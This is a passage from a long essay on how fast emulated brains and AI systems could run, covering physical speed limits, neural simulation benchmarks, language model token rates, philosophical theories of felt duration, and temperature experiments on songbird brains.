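A smaller machine could go faster. If a signal takes a time T to cross the brain, and the machine is d metres wide, then

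s ≤ cT/d

where c is the speed of light. With T = 15 milliseconds, cT is 4,500 kilometres, which gives these maximum sizes:

| Speed factor | Widest possible machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 km |
| 1,000 | 4.5 km |
| 10^6 | 4.5 m |
| 3 × 10^7 | 15 cm |
| 10^9 | 4.5 mm |

So a human-speed emulation could be spread across a continent, while one with s = 10^9 would have to be about the size of a peppercorn. This limit depends only on the speed of light, so it also applies to a machine like Jordan's, which avoids the apparent Margolus–Levitin limit.

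The least certain figure here is the signal speed in the brain. Fifteen centimetres in 15 milliseconds is 10 metres per second, but *Scales* gives a range of 0.5 to 120 metres per second for human nerve fibres. The speed-up limit for a brain-sized machine would be 2.5 million at 120 metres per second and 600 million at 0.5. The fast end matters more, because an emulation has to keep even its fastest connections on schedule. But the fastest fibres mostly serve the muscles and skin, so 10 metres per second seems a reasonable figure for signals within the brain. I would treat the limit of 3 × 10^7 as uncertain by a factor of ten or so.

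The formula also includes only the time light would take to travel in a straight line. In a real machine, signals travel at perhaps half the speed of light, along wires that bend around other components. Fetching data from memory and computing how each neuron responds also take time.

The hardware also has to fit in the available space. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a human brain takes 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 arithmetic operations per second. If 3 petabytes had to fit into a 4.5-millimetre cube, each bit would have a space about 16 nanometres wide, enough for around 200,000 atoms. That isn't physically absurd, but the same cube also has to hold the processors, wiring and cooling.

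Heat looks like the harder problem. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. If each passes on about three signals per second, an emulation with s = 10^9 has to handle 3 × 10^23 signals per second. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so if each signal erased just one bit, the peppercorn would give off about 900 watts. A realistic calculation would probably erase hundreds of bits per signal. Hardware that avoids erasing information could use much less energy, and Hanson expects emulations to use it, but it saves the most energy when it runs slowly.

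The same reasoning shows why Lloyd's laptop couldn't use all its throughput to run one mind. If each arithmetic operation takes 10,000 bit flips, a human-speed emulation needs 10^23 flips per second, and the laptop's total throughput would run it about 5 × 10^27 times faster. A signal that takes 15 milliseconds in the brain would then have to arrive in 3 × 10^-30 seconds, but light travels only about a millionth of the width of a proton in that time.

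A one-kilogram black hole is small enough. By Lloyd's figures, its radius is 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, and it could store 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or nearly 5 petabytes. But it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and nobody knows whether a black hole can be programmed.

### What would speed cost?

Well below these limits, the speed of an emulation would probably depend on what people were willing to pay. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because the brain does so much in parallel. At low speeds, one circuit can simulate thousands of neurons in turn. To double the speed, the owner can buy twice as many circuits and have each simulate half as many neurons. Each subjective hour then uses twice the hardware for half the time, so it costs the same as before.

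This stops working when there is nothing left to divide up, and going faster requires faster circuits. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. To estimate it, *Scales* compares brains with electronics in two ways:

- Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres.
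- The fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts.

A circuit has to switch many times to work out whether one neuron should fire, so the possible speedup is lower than 10 billion. Hanson supposes that a parallel program could do this in 10,000 cycles of the fastest circuits, which gives a speedup of about a million. He doesn't derive the 10,000 cycles from a working model of a neuron. He thinks speedups of at least a million are feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. Mogensen cites Hanson's comparisons when he writes that an emulation could conceivably fit many lifetimes into a few hours. With s = 10^6, an 80-year life would take 42 minutes.

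In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that the cost of running a digital mind stays roughly proportional to its speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, he guesses, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and this increase grows without limit as the speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

The energy and communication needed for each simulated second could start to climb well before this point. Chips generally use more energy per operation at higher clock speeds, and dividing a brain among more processors increases the traffic between them. If each processor simulates a cube of brain tissue, halving the cube's width leaves it with an eighth of the neurons but a quarter of the surface, so about twice as many signals per neuron have to cross between processors.

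In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation named Anna runs twice as fast as one named Ben. She needs about twice as much computing power, but the same amount of memory to store her mind. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money only until memory makes up most of its cost. Hanson thinks this point lies at least a million times below human speed.

An emulation's speed also affects what size of body suits it and how far away its companions can be. Small limbs swing faster than large ones, so a faster mind can naturally control a proportionally smaller body. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would have a body about a millimetre tall, and gravity would seem weaker to it and wind stronger. Kilo-ems must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At that distance a message and its reply take 0.1 milliseconds,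 which is 0.1 seconds at a kilo-em's pace. If they were on opposite sides of the Earth, each would have time for more than two minutes of thinking before a reply arrived.

### How fast are brain simulations today?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but neuroscientists measure how fast their simulations of neural networks run. A simulation that takes ten seconds to reproduce one second of activity runs at a tenth of biological speed. This is the same kind of ratio as s, although the networks below are far simpler than brains and there is no particular reason to think they have minds.

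The standard speed test is a 2014 model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups competed to run it faster. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. In 2018 the fastest simulation ran at about half of biological speed, and a year later a machine called SpiNNaker matched biological speed. A cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips reached 20 times biological speed in 2023.

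The current record is only slightly higher. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran the model at 22.7 times biological speed on four chips made by the company Graphcore. Each simulated step has four phases:

1. Every core updates its own neurons and records which of them have fired.
2. The cores gather these signals, called spikes, into compact lists.
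3. They send the lists to the cores that hold the receiving synapses.
4. Those cores look up the strength and delay of each synapse and pass the signal on to the right neurons.

A step usually covers 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, so at 22.7 times biological speed the chips must finish all four phases in 4.4 microseconds. The arithmetic is easy, and updating the neurons takes the smallest share of the time. Most simulators spend much of their time fetching synapse data from separate memory chips. The Graphcore chips avoid this because each core has its own fast memory.

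Schöfmann and colleagues also tried eight chips instead of four, but the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times biological speed. This is probably the clearest demonstration of the difference between throughput and latency. The eight chips could have run two copies of the network at 22.7 times biological speed, with four chips on each, but using all eight for one copy made it slower.

Energy would be a problem at larger scales too. The record run used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse. At that rate, a network with 100 trillion synapses and similar activity would draw about 4 megawatts at human speed, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. At 1,000 times human speed it would draw 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

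Much faster hardware exists for small networks. BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. Each neuron is a physical circuit whose voltage rises and falls as a real neuron's does, but on a much shorter timescale, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the neuron's behavior step by step. This design limits the network's size and flexibility. Schöfmann and colleagues note that each neuron circuit has 256 synapses and each chip 131,072, which works out to 512 neurons per chip. The cortical model has 3,880 synapses per neuron and would need more than 2,000 chips. Signals between the chips would also have to travel fast enough for a network running 1,000 times faster than biology.

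Larger simulations run slower than biology. In 2025, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that this speed was impressive for such a detailed model, which divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments. The model had no plasticity, the process by which a brain rewires itself as it learns, and it left out the chemicals that adjust how neurons behave.

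| Network | Neurons | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|
| One BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | about 1,000 |
| Cortical model on four Graphcore chips (2026) | 77,000 | 22.7 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | nearly 10 million | 1/32 |
| Simplified network on Japan's K computer | 1.86 billion | about 1/2,500 |
| Simplified human-scale network (2024) | 86 billion | about 1/120 |

The K computer figure comes from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and the human-scale figure from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the neuron models differ so much in detail. But no network in the table with more than a few million neurons runs at close to biological speed.

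The LessWrong essay also estimates that a human emulation might reach about five times human speed on current hardware. Holding the state of its synapses alone would require around 20,000 high-end AI chips. Each chip would simulate about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time. At five times human speed, a step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication, but at ten times the limit falls to 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the computing. Beyond 100 times, the essay argues, a step would last less than a microsecond, and a single round trip over the network would use all of it.

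That last argument is too pessimistic, I think, because it assumes that every signal has to arrive before the next step begins.

Long-distance signals in a brain take many of a simulation's time steps to arrive, so a simulator has that long to deliver them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this slack in a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The software sends urgent spikes first, then uses any spare capacity for spikes due in later steps. The average delay in the model is about 76 steps. One hop across the supercomputer's network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a signal with a biological delay of 15 milliseconds would have time for one hop even at 14,000 times human speed. To benefit from these long delays, engineers would have to keep closely connected neurons on the same chip, since some signals are due after a single step.

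Network latency is therefore probably not what keeps large simulations slow at present. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main bottlenecks. Better engineering could improve both a great deal before the speed of light became the problem. Light travels 1.3 kilometres in the 4.4 microseconds that the record-holding chips take for one step.

### How fast are language models?

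A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token normally depends on the ones before it, so latency limits how fast the model can write a single reply.

To produce a token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 5 terabytes per second. Reading them takes 20 milliseconds, so a user gets at most 50 tokens per second. But the hardware can read the parameters once and produce a token for each of many users. With 100 users, it could produce up to 5,000 tokens per second in total, while each user still gets about 50.

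Each additional user makes every step longer, because the chips have more arithmetic to do and another conversation to read. If a step takes 40 milliseconds with 500 users, each user gets only 25 tokens per second, although the total rises to 12,500. These numbers are invented, but a company running a model does have to choose between faster replies and more output from the same hardware. Dividing the parameters among more chips shortens the time needed to read them, but the chips then have to exchange results many times per token.

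Whether a model's mind, if it has one, runs faster than a person's depends on whether we measure output speed or reaction time. People speak at roughly three or four tokens per second, so a model that writes 50 might seem to live through more than ten seconds for each of ours. By reaction time, the large models discussed in *Ultra Instinct* (2025) were slower than people. The paper reports that they took about half a second to begin a reply and describes them as "1-2hz intelligence", while people in conversation switch at about 5 to 10 hertz.

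We can't infer much about felt time from either comparison. Speech is a small part of what a brain does in a second, and a token isn't a fixed amount of processing. One model may do a hundred times as much arithmetic per token as another, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Some systems also use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. This produces text faster without speeding up any step of the large model's processing.

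The speed factor still applies when comparing the same model on different hardware. But a smaller model that writes twice as fast as a larger one doesn't have s = 2 relative to it, because the two do different processing.

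## Would a faster mind live through more experienced time?

Computers might one day run an emulation a thousand or even a million times faster than a brain. To judge whether the emulation would live through proportionally more felt time, people usually compare two runs of the same mind at different speeds. For exact copies, this comparison gives fairly good reason to think that felt duration rises in proportion to speed. It helps much less with other kinds of mind, because for those we would need to know what felt duration consists in, and philosophers disagree about that.

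### The argument from a uniform speed-up

Suppose an emulation spends a four-hour afternoon in a virtual world at human speed. Its owner then runs the same afternoon again with both the emulation and the virtual world going 1,000 times faster, and it is over in 14.4 seconds. The argument that the two afternoons feel equally long goes like this:

1. The fast run goes through the same steps as the slow run, and every step takes a thousandth of the time.
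2. A uniform speed-up preserves every relation between the steps. The same thoughts, reports and memories occur, in the same order and number. A conversation that filled a tenth of the slow run fills a tenth of the fast one, and if the emulation sighs at the end that it has been a long afternoon, it does so in both.
3. What a mind experiences depends on what its processes do, meaning how they respond to inputs and to one another. So the two runs contain the same experiences.
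4. How long an experience feels is part of what it is like to have it. So the two runs have the same felt duration.
5. The fast run fits this felt duration into a thousandth of the clock time, so it contains 1,000 times as much felt time per second.

An afternoon that lasts T hours at normal speed takes T/s hours at speed factor s and still feels like T hours. This is the proportional rule: felt duration = s × objective duration.

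The first two steps follow from the definition of a uniform speed-up. The claim that experience follows function is a version of functionalism, a popular but disputed theory of the mind. The argument also works only if functionalists don't count absolute speed as part of function. If the emulation had a microphone in the computer room, the fast run would react to a knock on the door in a fraction of a millisecond, so the two runs would behave differently towards the outside world. But it isn't obvious why this should affect an emulation that receives no outside input.

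Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, reaches a similar conclusion about a thought experiment by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Everything on Speeded-Up Earth happens twice as fast as it does here, and Fast Oscar lives there as the counterpart of Oscar on our Earth. Phillips holds that the two have exactly the same awareness of duration. He compares the case to a planet where everything is twice as big, including the inhabitants, so nothing looks unusually large to them. But Peacocke uses Speeded-Up Earth to argue for the opposite conclusion, and Phillips accepts that a gradual speed-up during someone's waking life would need more careful thought.

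### The conversation argument

*The Subject in Subjective Time* gives a more intuitive reason to think that experience keeps pace with function. It starts from a "modest functionalist claim": when a brain hears, thinks and replies, the mind has the corresponding experiences. This rules out the idea that the mind passively watches a film shot from its own body's point of view.

A conversation that normally takes an hour would take two if you had it with someone whose mind runs at half human speed. If slowing down their brain left their experience running at its old pace, they would have experienced the entire conversation after one hour, including a goodbye that you won't say for another hour. If both your minds ran at double speed instead, the conversation would be over in half an hour. With their experience still at its old pace, the other person would by then have answered all your questions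 but experienced hearing only half of them. The author compares this mismatch to jet lag, and thinks it is especially absurd in the slow case, where the experience comes before the event.

This is a good argument about *when* experiences happen, but it is less convincing about how long they *feel*. If it works, the experience of hearing a sentence has to happen while the mind processes that sentence, however fast the processing goes. Someone could accept that a kilo-em, running at 1,000 times human speed, hears each word exactly when it processes the word, and still insist that each word feels a thousandth as long. On this view, the kilo-em would be sincere but wrong when it reported that the conversation had felt as long as any other. This position isn't contradictory, but it implies that felt duration never affects what anyone thinks, says or remembers about duration. Most people who believe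 that experience follows function will probably find that as strange as the jet lag.

The author argues that the argument doesn't depend on computers, since it works equally well if a warlock casts a slow-motion spell on an ordinary brain. It therefore survives the objection that a simulated brain isn't conscious, just as simulated rain isn't wet. Another objection is that minds depend on some crucial process whose speed nothing can change. The author finds such a process hard to picture, unless someone makes it up just to block the argument. The speed of light limits how fast a mind can run, but not how slowly. It would also be a strange coincidence if human brains already ran at the highest possible speed.

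### When only part of a mind speeds up

The proportional rule assumes that all of a mind's processes speed up together, but engineers might be able to speed up only some of them. Suppose a process they can't speed up takes a tenth of the time needed for a thought. If everything else runs 1,000 times faster, the whole thought gets only about ten times faster.

It also matters which processes speed up. If only deliberate reasoning got faster, the person would probably just feel their mind racing. *The Subject in Subjective Time* suggests imagining your thoughts speeding up one type at a time. At some point your experience would change from racing thoughts to a world in slow motion, and the thoughts that caused the change would be the ones that set the rate of felt time. Nobody can run this test yet, and the change might be gradual.

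Speeding up perception alone might have the opposite effect. Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, argues that if our eyes delivered more snapshots per second but we thought no faster, the world would seem to speed up, like an action film that cuts between shots too quickly to follow.

Speeding up the whole mind doesn't speed up the outside world. At the emulation's own pace, a camera that takes 60 pictures per second gives a kilo-em a new picture only once every 17 seconds, and a human's fifth-of-a-second pause before answering a question lasts more than three minutes. A slow run would go through the same processing only if it saw the outside world slowed down 1,000 times. So if a kilo-em spends a day watching the outside world, the argument implies that its day feels as long as 2.7 years of watching extreme slow-motion footage, which is very different from 2.7 years of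 ordinary life.

Many emulations would presumably pause while they waited. An emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed but is active for only 1% of the day would have ten days of felt time per calendar day, not 1,000. Estimates of felt time therefore have to use the average speed over the whole period, including pauses.

### Theories that tie experience to a physical time scale

On some theories, experience depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system rather than on its function, and these causes and effects have their own time scale.

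The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is the best worked-out example. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system in its current state. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) applies the theory to the feeling that time flows.

Their model is a row of seven units, which stand for neurons or something similar. Each unit influences one neighbour much more strongly than the other, so influence runs mainly in one direction. A chain of cells outside the row feeds it sound, passing each signal along so that older sounds reach units further down. At any moment the row holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds or so, although its current state lasts only about 30 milliseconds.

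Comolatti and colleagues then calculate that 79 of the 127 possible groups of units have causes and effects as a group, beyond those of their parts. Because influence runs mainly one way, the causes of these groups tend to lie towards the "now" end of the row and their effects towards the "then" end. The groups overlap and contain one another in an ordered way, and according to the theory, the feeling of moments slipping from now into the past is this ordered structure. The felt duration of a moment is the number of instants it includes, where an instant is the smallest part of the structure. On this theory, then, the flow of time we experience is a structure present all at once, not a process that unfolds by the clock.

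The 30 milliseconds are an assumption, consistent with experiments in which the shortest moments people can tell apart last 10 to 60 milliseconds. According to the theory, the correct interval is the one that gives the system the most *integrated information*, a measure of how much causal power the whole has beyond its parts. Comolatti and colleagues expect that in a brain this interval depends on how quickly synapses and cells work, so a system with faster parts could have shorter instants.

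They don't discuss emulations, but their account has rough implications for them. If engineers built a physical copy of a brain with the same causal structure but parts that worked 1,000 times faster, its instants would presumably last 30 microseconds. Each experience would still contain seven instants, now covering 210 microseconds of sound, and there would be 1,000 times as many distinct experiences per second. Experienced time therefore appears to scale in proportion to speed, but the account can't confirm this because it measures felt duration only within a single experience of the present and has no rule for adding up all the experiences in an hour.

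An emulation on an ordinary computer is a different case, because the theory concerns the causal structure of the hardware and not the program. A chip's wiring is nothing like a brain's, so the emulation might have very different experiences from the original person, or none, even if it behaved identically. Its speed factor might also have little to do with the length of its instants. If the owner speeds up the emulation by adding circuits, each circuit switches no faster than before, so there is no clear reason for the instants to get shorter.

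A theory with a fixed time scale would pose more of a problem for fast minds. If every conscious experience had to last at least 30 milliseconds in any system, a kilo-em would get through 30 seconds of human-speed thinking within a single experience. It might experience several sentences as simultaneous, or it might not be conscious at all. But it is hard to see why a time scale that suits neurons should apply to a machine made of much faster parts.

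### Felt duration as the pace of thought

We need an account of what felt duration is to compare minds that aren't copies of each other. Mogensen suggests starting with the psychological changes that make time seem to pass unusually slowly or quickly for a human, and then asking whether other kinds of mind normally differ from us in the same ways.

*Cognitivism* is Mogensen's name for the theory that felt duration depends on how fast events in the world unfold compared with our thinking. Phillips and Arstila both defend a version of it. They start from reports of accidents, in which people often say that a few seconds felt like minutes and that their thoughts raced.

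Phillips uses the example of a climber who falls for one second and says afterwards that the fall seemed to last much longer, perhaps ten seconds. If an experience lasted as long as the event seemed to last, her experience of falling would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground, even if the impact knocked her out.

Phillips solves this by proposing that we perceive durations only in comparison with other things, including the stream of thoughts, images and memories that accompanies what we see and hear. During the fall, an unusual amount of this activity takes place in one second. The climber's experience lasts only a second, but the climber correctly perceives the fall as lasting as long as a great deal of thinking.

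This also explains why survivors tend to say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. People remember roughly how much they think, and how much happens around them, in a normal second. The world seems slow if they assume they were thinking at their usual pace, and their thinking seems fast if they assume the world was moving at its usual pace.

Arstila adds that fast thinking can't feel fast unless we have some sense of what is normal. Someone who sees a robot turning champagne bottles in a winery for the first time can't tell whether it is working unusually quickly. Arstila suggests that our sense of normal speed adapts to prevailing conditions, and mentions a patient whose movements Parkinson's disease had made very slow. They seemed normal to the patient, except when there was a clock to check them against.

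Cognitivists have to be careful about what they identify with felt duration, because a mind may adapt to a change in its speed. Suppose an emulation is watching the outside world when someone moves it to hardware that is 1,000 times faster. At first the world would seem to have almost stopped. After a few subjective years the emulation might get used to this, and the feeling of slowness would fade, but it would still do 1,000 times as much thinking per second as before the move. So if felt duration is the feeling that time is passing slowly, it would return to normal, and only the amount of thinking would stay proportional to speed.

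### Felt duration as a count of frames or a range of actions

The frame theory goes back to the nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who thought that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defended a modern version in 2014. As Mogensen explains, she holds that everything within one frame feels as if it takes one unit of subjective time, so the felt duration of an event is the number of frames it fills. If a person has 10 frames per second and a bird has 50, a two-second song feels 20 units long to the person and 100 to the bird.

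Merino-Rajme thinks people keep a rough count of the frames. Mogensen points out that the theory doesn't need this, which is helpful because most people don't notice any frames. We could measure experienced time by the number of frames, whether or not the person was aware of them. If the frame rate changed, the person might still notice indirectly, by seeing details that had previously been a blur.

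Experiments offer some support for the idea that experience comes in separate frames, but their interpretation is disputed. Even if experience does come in frames, counting them seems to give the wrong duration when only the frame rate changes. A film shot at 120 frames per second isn't twice as long as one shot at 60. *The Subject in Subjective Time* makes the same point with the conversation argument. If more frames meant more felt time while the mind still processed your words at its old pace, the jet lag would return. Extra frames alone seem to add only detail, so frame rate is a good guide to felt duration only if the rest of the mind speeds up with it.

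The philosopher Simon Prosser instead explains felt duration through action. On this theory, which Mogensen summarises, our perception includes what we could do about the things around us. How fast time seems to pass depends on the possibilities for action we perceive in a given interval. A much quicker creature could catch a falling mug that most people would be too slow to save, so the fall would seem longer to that creature. Mogensen considers this theory close to cognitivism, except that it concerns only action.

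### Lee's denial that experience has a built-in length

Lee imagines two people called Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly, and the same is true of every other duration and rate of change that both can perceive. The world seems slower to Slowly, so Slowly's brain processes that track time may well be the faster ones. Neither has to be mistaken, because both might perceive durations accurately relative to their own brain processes, much as a child and an adult could both correctly see a table's size relative to their own bodies.

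Lee thinks that felt duration is not a quantity that a mind can have more or less of. This conflicts with what Lee calls the Phenomenal Metric view, which explains the difference by saying that every stream of consciousness has its own measure of length, and that Slowly's stream contains twice as many felt minutes per clock minute. The proportional rule seems to assume this view, since it treats felt duration as such a quantity.

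One of his reasons is that a single measure for the whole stream would have to stretch time in all the senses together. Experiments on time illusions suggest that a sound can seem longer without any change in what people see at the same moment. A defender could reply that each sense has its own measure, but then it is hard to say how many measures there are, or which one determines how long an hour feels.

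His main reason concerns how experience is organised. Suppose you hear three notes in a row. On the *extended* view, your experience of the melody is a process with parts: you experience the first note, then the second, then the third. On the *atomic* view, which Lee prefers, one experience presents all three notes together as coming one after another, in the way that a page of sheet music shows a sequence all at once. An atom of experience may last for a short time, and atoms may overlap, but no atom contains shorter experiences as parts. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* also covers a third position, that consciousness is momentary and we are never directly aware of change.)

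An extended experience could easily have a built-in length, because it is a measurable process. On the atomic view, each atom of experience has its own feeling of duration. One atom might include the feeling of a melody lasting about a second. But five minutes of experience is only a long series of atoms, and the series as a whole has no feeling of duration.

Lee favours the atomic view because of how the brain seems to work out what is happening over time. Signals from a moving object reach the eye one after another, and the brain has to combine them before it can register the movement. Lee thinks we experience the combined result, which represents the whole movement at once. This is plausible for short events, but it assumes that the earlier processing contributes to experience only through its result, which a defender of the extended view could deny.

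If Lee is right, the argument from a uniform speed-up rests on a false premise, that how long an experience feels is part of what it is like. The slow and fast runs of the four-hour afternoon contain the same atoms of experience in the same order. But neither series has a total felt length, so the fast run does not fit the same felt length into less time.

### Why information per second isn't felt duration

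A natural reply to Lee is that the fast run clearly has 1,000 times more of *something* per second, and that we could call this felt duration. The obvious candidate is information. Lee lists several ways to measure it:

- how improbable the perceived scene was beforehand, which is the standard measure in information theory
- how large a representation the brain needs for the scene, for example in yes-or-no questions
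- how finely the senses can tell things apart in time or space
- how many noticeable events occur that the brain could use as cues to the passage of time

In ordinary life, none of these matches how long time feels very well. If you close your eyes, you take in far less information, but time doesn't speed up. Hearing can separate events much more finely in time than sight can, but time doesn't pass more slowly when you listen than when you look.

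Lee also thinks that the reply confuses causing a sense of duration with being one. The brain might use the flow of information to estimate how much time has passed, as a prisoner might by counting meals. But information flow isn't sufficient for a sense of duration, because a creature could take in plenty of information without any mechanism for tracking time. Nor is it necessary, because a creature could track time with a dedicated clock in its brain that ignored the flow of information. He expects the same problem to affect any other measure of how densely experience is packed, including frames per second.

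This objection depends on Lee's assumption that felt duration must involve some *sense* of duration. Someone who counts frames might say that a creature without any clock still has more experience in an hour than in a minute, even if it can't tell which was longer. Lee agrees that the amount of information is one interesting measure of how much experience a mind has, but denies that it measures how long the experience feels. So part of the disagreement is about whether "felt duration" should mean a feeling of length or an amount of experience. The argument from a uniform speed-up supports scaling with speed more directly for the amount of experience than for the feeling of length.

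Lee uses the example of a film to show that people don't feel the rate of their own felt time. Quickly watches a two-hour film at normal speed, and Slowly watches it at double speed in one hour. Their experiences could match at every point in the story, although time passes at different rates for them. (Lee's draft has the two names the other way round, which seems to be a slip.) A mind can't tell from its experience alone how much clock time it is using. The same would be true of an emulation that ran first at human speed and then 1,000 times faster in a virtual world.

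Lee's alternative is the Retrospective View, on which a long experience has a felt duration only in the sense that, looking back, it seems to have lasted a certain time. This impression is presumably about how the experience's clock duration compares with the brain processes that keep time, so Quickly and Slowly can have different impressions of the same five minutes and both be right. The view comes close to treating felt duration as judged duration, though Lee means how long something seems to have lasted, not merely how long a person believes it lasted.

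Lee admits that his view has awkward consequences. Our impression of how long an experience lasted can change later, so one experience can have several retrospective durations. If someone was too disoriented to form any impression, their experience had no felt duration. The view also implies that tampering with a person's memory today could change how long yesterday's experience was for them, which seems wrong. Lee accepts these consequences because he finds the case for atomic experience convincing, and because nothing we notice by introspection directly contradicts his view.

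### What the theories imply for a mind 1,000 times faster

None of these theories was designed for emulations, so the entries below are inferences from each theory's account of what felt duration is. The outside world has its own column because it doesn't speed up with the emulation.

| Theory | Emulation in an equally fast virtual world | Emulation watching the outside world | Minds for which the theory gives no clear answer |
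|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of thought | 1,000 times as much thinking per clock second; virtual events feel as long as usual | Outside events feel up to 1,000 times longer, perhaps only until the emulation adapts | Minds whose thinking has no common unit with ours |
| Frames | 1,000 times as many frames per clock second | The same | Minds whose experience is continuous |
| Actions | 1,000 times as many possible actions per clock second | Depends on what body the emulation controls | Minds that can't act, or that act in very different ways |
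| Lee's Retrospective View | Each virtual hour seems afterwards like an hour, but has no built-in length | Each clock hour may seem afterwards like about six weeks | Minds that form no impression of how long things lasted |

In the virtual world, everything speeds up together. The emulation has 1,000 times as many thoughts, frames and possible actions per second, so we can't use this case to determine which of these felt duration consists in. Lee's view is the exception, since it allows 1,000 times as many impressions of an hour per clock hour but no underlying total amount of felt time.

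The action theory is the most sensitive to the emulation's surroundings. A kilo-em that controls a human-sized robot can't move the robot's arm faster than the motors allow, so it has little more chance of catching a falling mug than a person does. On Prosser's theory, the fall might seem to last about as long as it does for us, even though the emulation could send a few emails before the mug lands. Being able to send those emails would make the fall seem longer only if the emulation's perception of the mug includes possibilities for action that have nothing to do with the mug.

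For minds that weren't copied from brains, the gaps are more serious. Mogensen doubts that there are natural units for an amount of thinking. Human minds may be similar enough for rough comparisons, but he says that comparing amounts of thinking between very different minds could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

The frame theory provides a unit of experienced time only for minds whose experience comes in frames. Mogensen sees nothing in the nature of consciousness that rules out a mind whose experience is continuous. One could say that the number of frames in such a mind is undefined, infinite, or exactly one for each unbroken period of consciousness. If it is one, eight unbroken hours awake would be no longer for that mind than one second awake. Even when a system works in steps, the theory has no rule for deciding which steps are frames.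 A language model computes one token at a time, but we would need a further argument to show that each token is a frame of experience.

The theories can also contradict one another about the same machine. A conscious robot might take in a new picture of its surroundings 1,000 times per second but need a second to finish a simple thought. If humans have about ten frames per second, the frame theory implies the robot lives through 100 times as much felt time as we do. If felt duration is the pace of thought, the robot may live through less than we do. Mogensen warns against assuming that felt duration is only one thing, and an hour of this robot's life might well be very long in one sense and short in another.

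## What do experiments on humans and animals show about felt speed?

Researchers have studied felt speed indirectly by cooling or warming parts of brains, raising people's body temperature, dropping people from a tower, and comparing species whose nervous systems work at different rates. Nobody has run a whole brain at twice its usual speed, and there is no emulation to test at different speeds.

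A uniform speed-up of the brain would change many abilities together. Suppose someone's brain ran 20% faster for an afternoon. If they tried to press a button after exactly a minute, without a clock, they would press it after 50 seconds. They would guess that a 60-second film clip had lasted 72 seconds. They would also react sooner, do more mental arithmetic in the same time, find music slow, and see separate flashes in a lamp that flickers too fast for everyone else. If only the button press and the guess changed, then probably only the person's sense of elapsed time had sped up, not their whole mind. Most of the experiments below measured only one or two of these effects, usually judgements of duration.

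### Cooling part of a brain

Temperature is the nearest thing to a speed control for living neurons. Most biological processes run two or three times slower when cooled by 10 °C. In the small circuit that drives a crab's stomach muscles, for example, three types of cell fire in turn. At 15 °C they fire more slowly than at 23 °C, but in the same order and with much the same relative timing.

Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, ran a similar experiment on singing zebra finches. A zebra finch repeats a motif that lasts between half a second and a second, and its timing varies by only about 1% between performances. Long and Fee placed a small electric cooler over HVC, a brain region that helps produce the song. All ten birds sang more slowly when HVC was cooled. Their motifs lengthened by 16.9% to 44.9%, with an average of about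 2.8% per degree of cooling.

The song's syllables, the details within them and the silent gaps between them all got longer, while the quality of the sound hardly changed. The gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. The most affected bird sang at a speed factor of about s = 0.69.

But only one part of the brain had changed speed, and the effect depended on which part. Long and Fee also cooled RA, the region that receives HVC's output and passes it on towards the muscles. In anaesthetised birds, cooling RA by 10 °C slowed its neurons' spontaneous firing by a factor of 2.5. In four singing birds, cooling RA had no detectable effect on the song's timing after Long and Fee corrected for the cooling that spread to HVC. So slower neurons don't always mean slower behaviour. Long and Fee suggest that the neurons in HVC set off one another like a row of dominoes, and that cooling adds a small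 delay at each step.

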